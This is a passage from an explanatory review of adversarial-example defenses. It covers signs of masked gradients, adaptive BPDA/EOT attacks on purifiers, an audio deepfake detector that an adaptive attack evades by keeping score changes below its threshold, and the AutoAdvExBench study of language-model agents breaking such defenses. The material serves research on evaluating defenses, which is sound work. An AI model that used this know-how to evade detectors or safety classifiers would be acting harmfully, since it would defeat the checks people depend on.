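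Preprocessing can also help by forcing attacks to make larger changes. If the smallest successful change to an image grows from 1 brightness step to 3, the image becomes robust at a budget of 2/255. The gain is real but disappears at 4/255. Researchers can easily overestimate it, because the best attack may need a much smaller change than the attack they tested.

### Five signs of masked gradients

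Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defense is masking its gradients. The right-hand column gives the cases where published tests showed them.

| Sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | JPEG and total variation minimization, with attacks that ignored the preprocessor |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones | Thermometer encoding; in a similar way, the Hyperprior codec, where an attack that ignored the codec did better |
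| Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time | Q-MLLM; feature squeezing on MNIST |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No published test of the seven cases |
| A larger budget does not increase the success rate | Q-MLLM |

When a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, Athalye and colleagues suspect that the iterative attack is stuck at a local minimum. With JPEG and total variation minimization, the iterative attacks more likely did worse because they relied on fine changes that the preprocessor erased. The one-step attack's better result still showed that the evaluation had not found the best attack.

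Athalye and colleagues suggest randomly sampling at least 100,000 points within the perturbation budget. In an image with thousands of values, that many samples can still miss adversarial examples that are common, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. A related symptom appeared with the Hyperprior codec, where a random vector worked about as well as the gradient.

A weak attack can also pass checks on gradients, as happened when the designers of the barrage tested their defense. Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues tested for all five signs when evaluating adversarial training.

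### How researchers test preprocessors in 2026

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that poor evaluations often hold back progress, even on the relatively simple problem of small perturbations. Testing practice has improved since 2018, but unevenly. Some papers from 2026 still use only attacks that ignore the preprocessor, while others include BPDA with the identity as the substitute and add EOT if the defense is random.

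Hoang and colleagues first attacked the classifier without the purifier, then ran BPDA for 20 steps on the full CIFAR-10 test set and for 200 steps on 1,000 images. With the largest search radius, accuracy was 69.08% after 20 steps and 67.9% after 200. The attack had nearly converged, but using a different substitute for the purifier might still find more errors.

Hoang and colleagues also give the attacker more information than Athalye and colleagues did in 2018. Their attacker knows the random numbers that the purifier uses, as well as their distribution, so the purifier behaves like a deterministic function and EOT is unnecessary. Under this test, four earlier versions of diffusion purification kept between 5% and 39% accuracy. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the setting may be less practical, but write that it gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy. Knowing the random numbers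 can only help the best possible attacker, but the accuracy left after one particular BPDA attack is still an upper bound on robustness.

Researchers use the same methods for sound. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) defends systems that distinguish synthetic speech from real recordings. Its preprocessor, DGAP, first purifies a recording lightly with a diffusion model. If this changes the detector's score by more than a threshold, DGAP purifies the original recording strongly. The score comparison resembles the feature-squeezing detector.

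The table gives equal error rates for AASIST, one of the tested detectors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fake recordings as often as it rejects real ones, so a lower rate is better for the defender.

| Preprocessor | Attack that ignores it | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92% | 64.17% |
| Quantization | 4.08% | 16.67% |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75% | 23.33% |
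| DiffPure (uniform diffusion purification) | 9.17% | 26.67% |
| DGAP | 4.25% | 25.00% |

The adaptive attack raised the error rate of every preprocessor in the table to more than 2.5 times its earlier value. It mostly defeated DGAP by keeping the change in the detector's score just below the threshold. DGAP flagged only 33% of the adaptive adversarial recordings, compared with 93% of those from attacks not designed to evade it. Simple quantization did best under the adaptive attack on this detector. DGAP did best on the other detector tested, but the attack raised that detector's error rate only to 23.33% even without a defense, so differences between the preprocessors were harder to see.

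These error rates are optimistic for the defender. Each attack had only 20 steps and averaged over 8 random draws per step, and Kayhan and Yan warn that more of either may do further damage. The test used 120 fake and 120 real recordings. Both their study and PurSAMERE use only the identity as a substitute in their adaptive attacks. Neither compares it with known derivatives or with a gradient-free attack, the comparisons that revealed weak evaluations of the barrage and thermometer encoding.

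### Attacks by language-model agents

An adaptive attack requires an expert to understand each defense and find a way around its broken gradient. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents can do this on their own. They searched about 612,000 papers for defenses against adversarial examples and found 211 diverse ones with public code, but could not get most of that code to run with a few hours of work. The benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defenses rewritten for a self-study course in code that is much easier to read.

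An agent receives the defense's code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images within a budget of 8/255, or 0.3 on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues count a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. Returning the images unchanged leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers therefore built an agent that works in four stages, which follow the steps a human attacker usually takes. The table shows how many of the 51 published implementations each model got through each stage.

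| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defense on image tensors | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average accuracy left | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 22 of the 51 defenses differentiable and broke 11. The benchmark covers all kinds of defenses, including some that were differentiable from the start, so 22 is not the number of shattered gradients the agent repaired.

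The agent's failures resemble those of human evaluators. Nine defenses ran, but the agent failed to make them differentiable, almost always because they contained a non-differentiable step with no obvious substitute. For another nine, the agent produced a nonzero gradient that gave no useful direction. In one case, its custom gradient returned the sum of the input pixels. When an obfuscated gradient kept the iterative attack from making progress, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

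Old software was also a major obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35. It also broke 13 of the 24 rewritten defenses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, which suggests that the agents' difficulties came largely from untidy research code. The counts are not fully consistent, since one figure caption lists 9 published defenses broken by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 6.

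Some of the defenses already had published attacks that the models may have seen in training. Any such exposure seems to have helped little, because success rates did not improve significantly even when the researchers gave the agent the attack paper. The researchers caution that a success in the benchmark does not conclusively refute a defense, since some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned. A failed attack is even weaker evidence about the defense, because it may only mean that the agent could not run the code.

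The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and that an ensemble of agents broke 37%, or about 19 of the 51. The ensemble broke 87% of the rewritten ones. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models.
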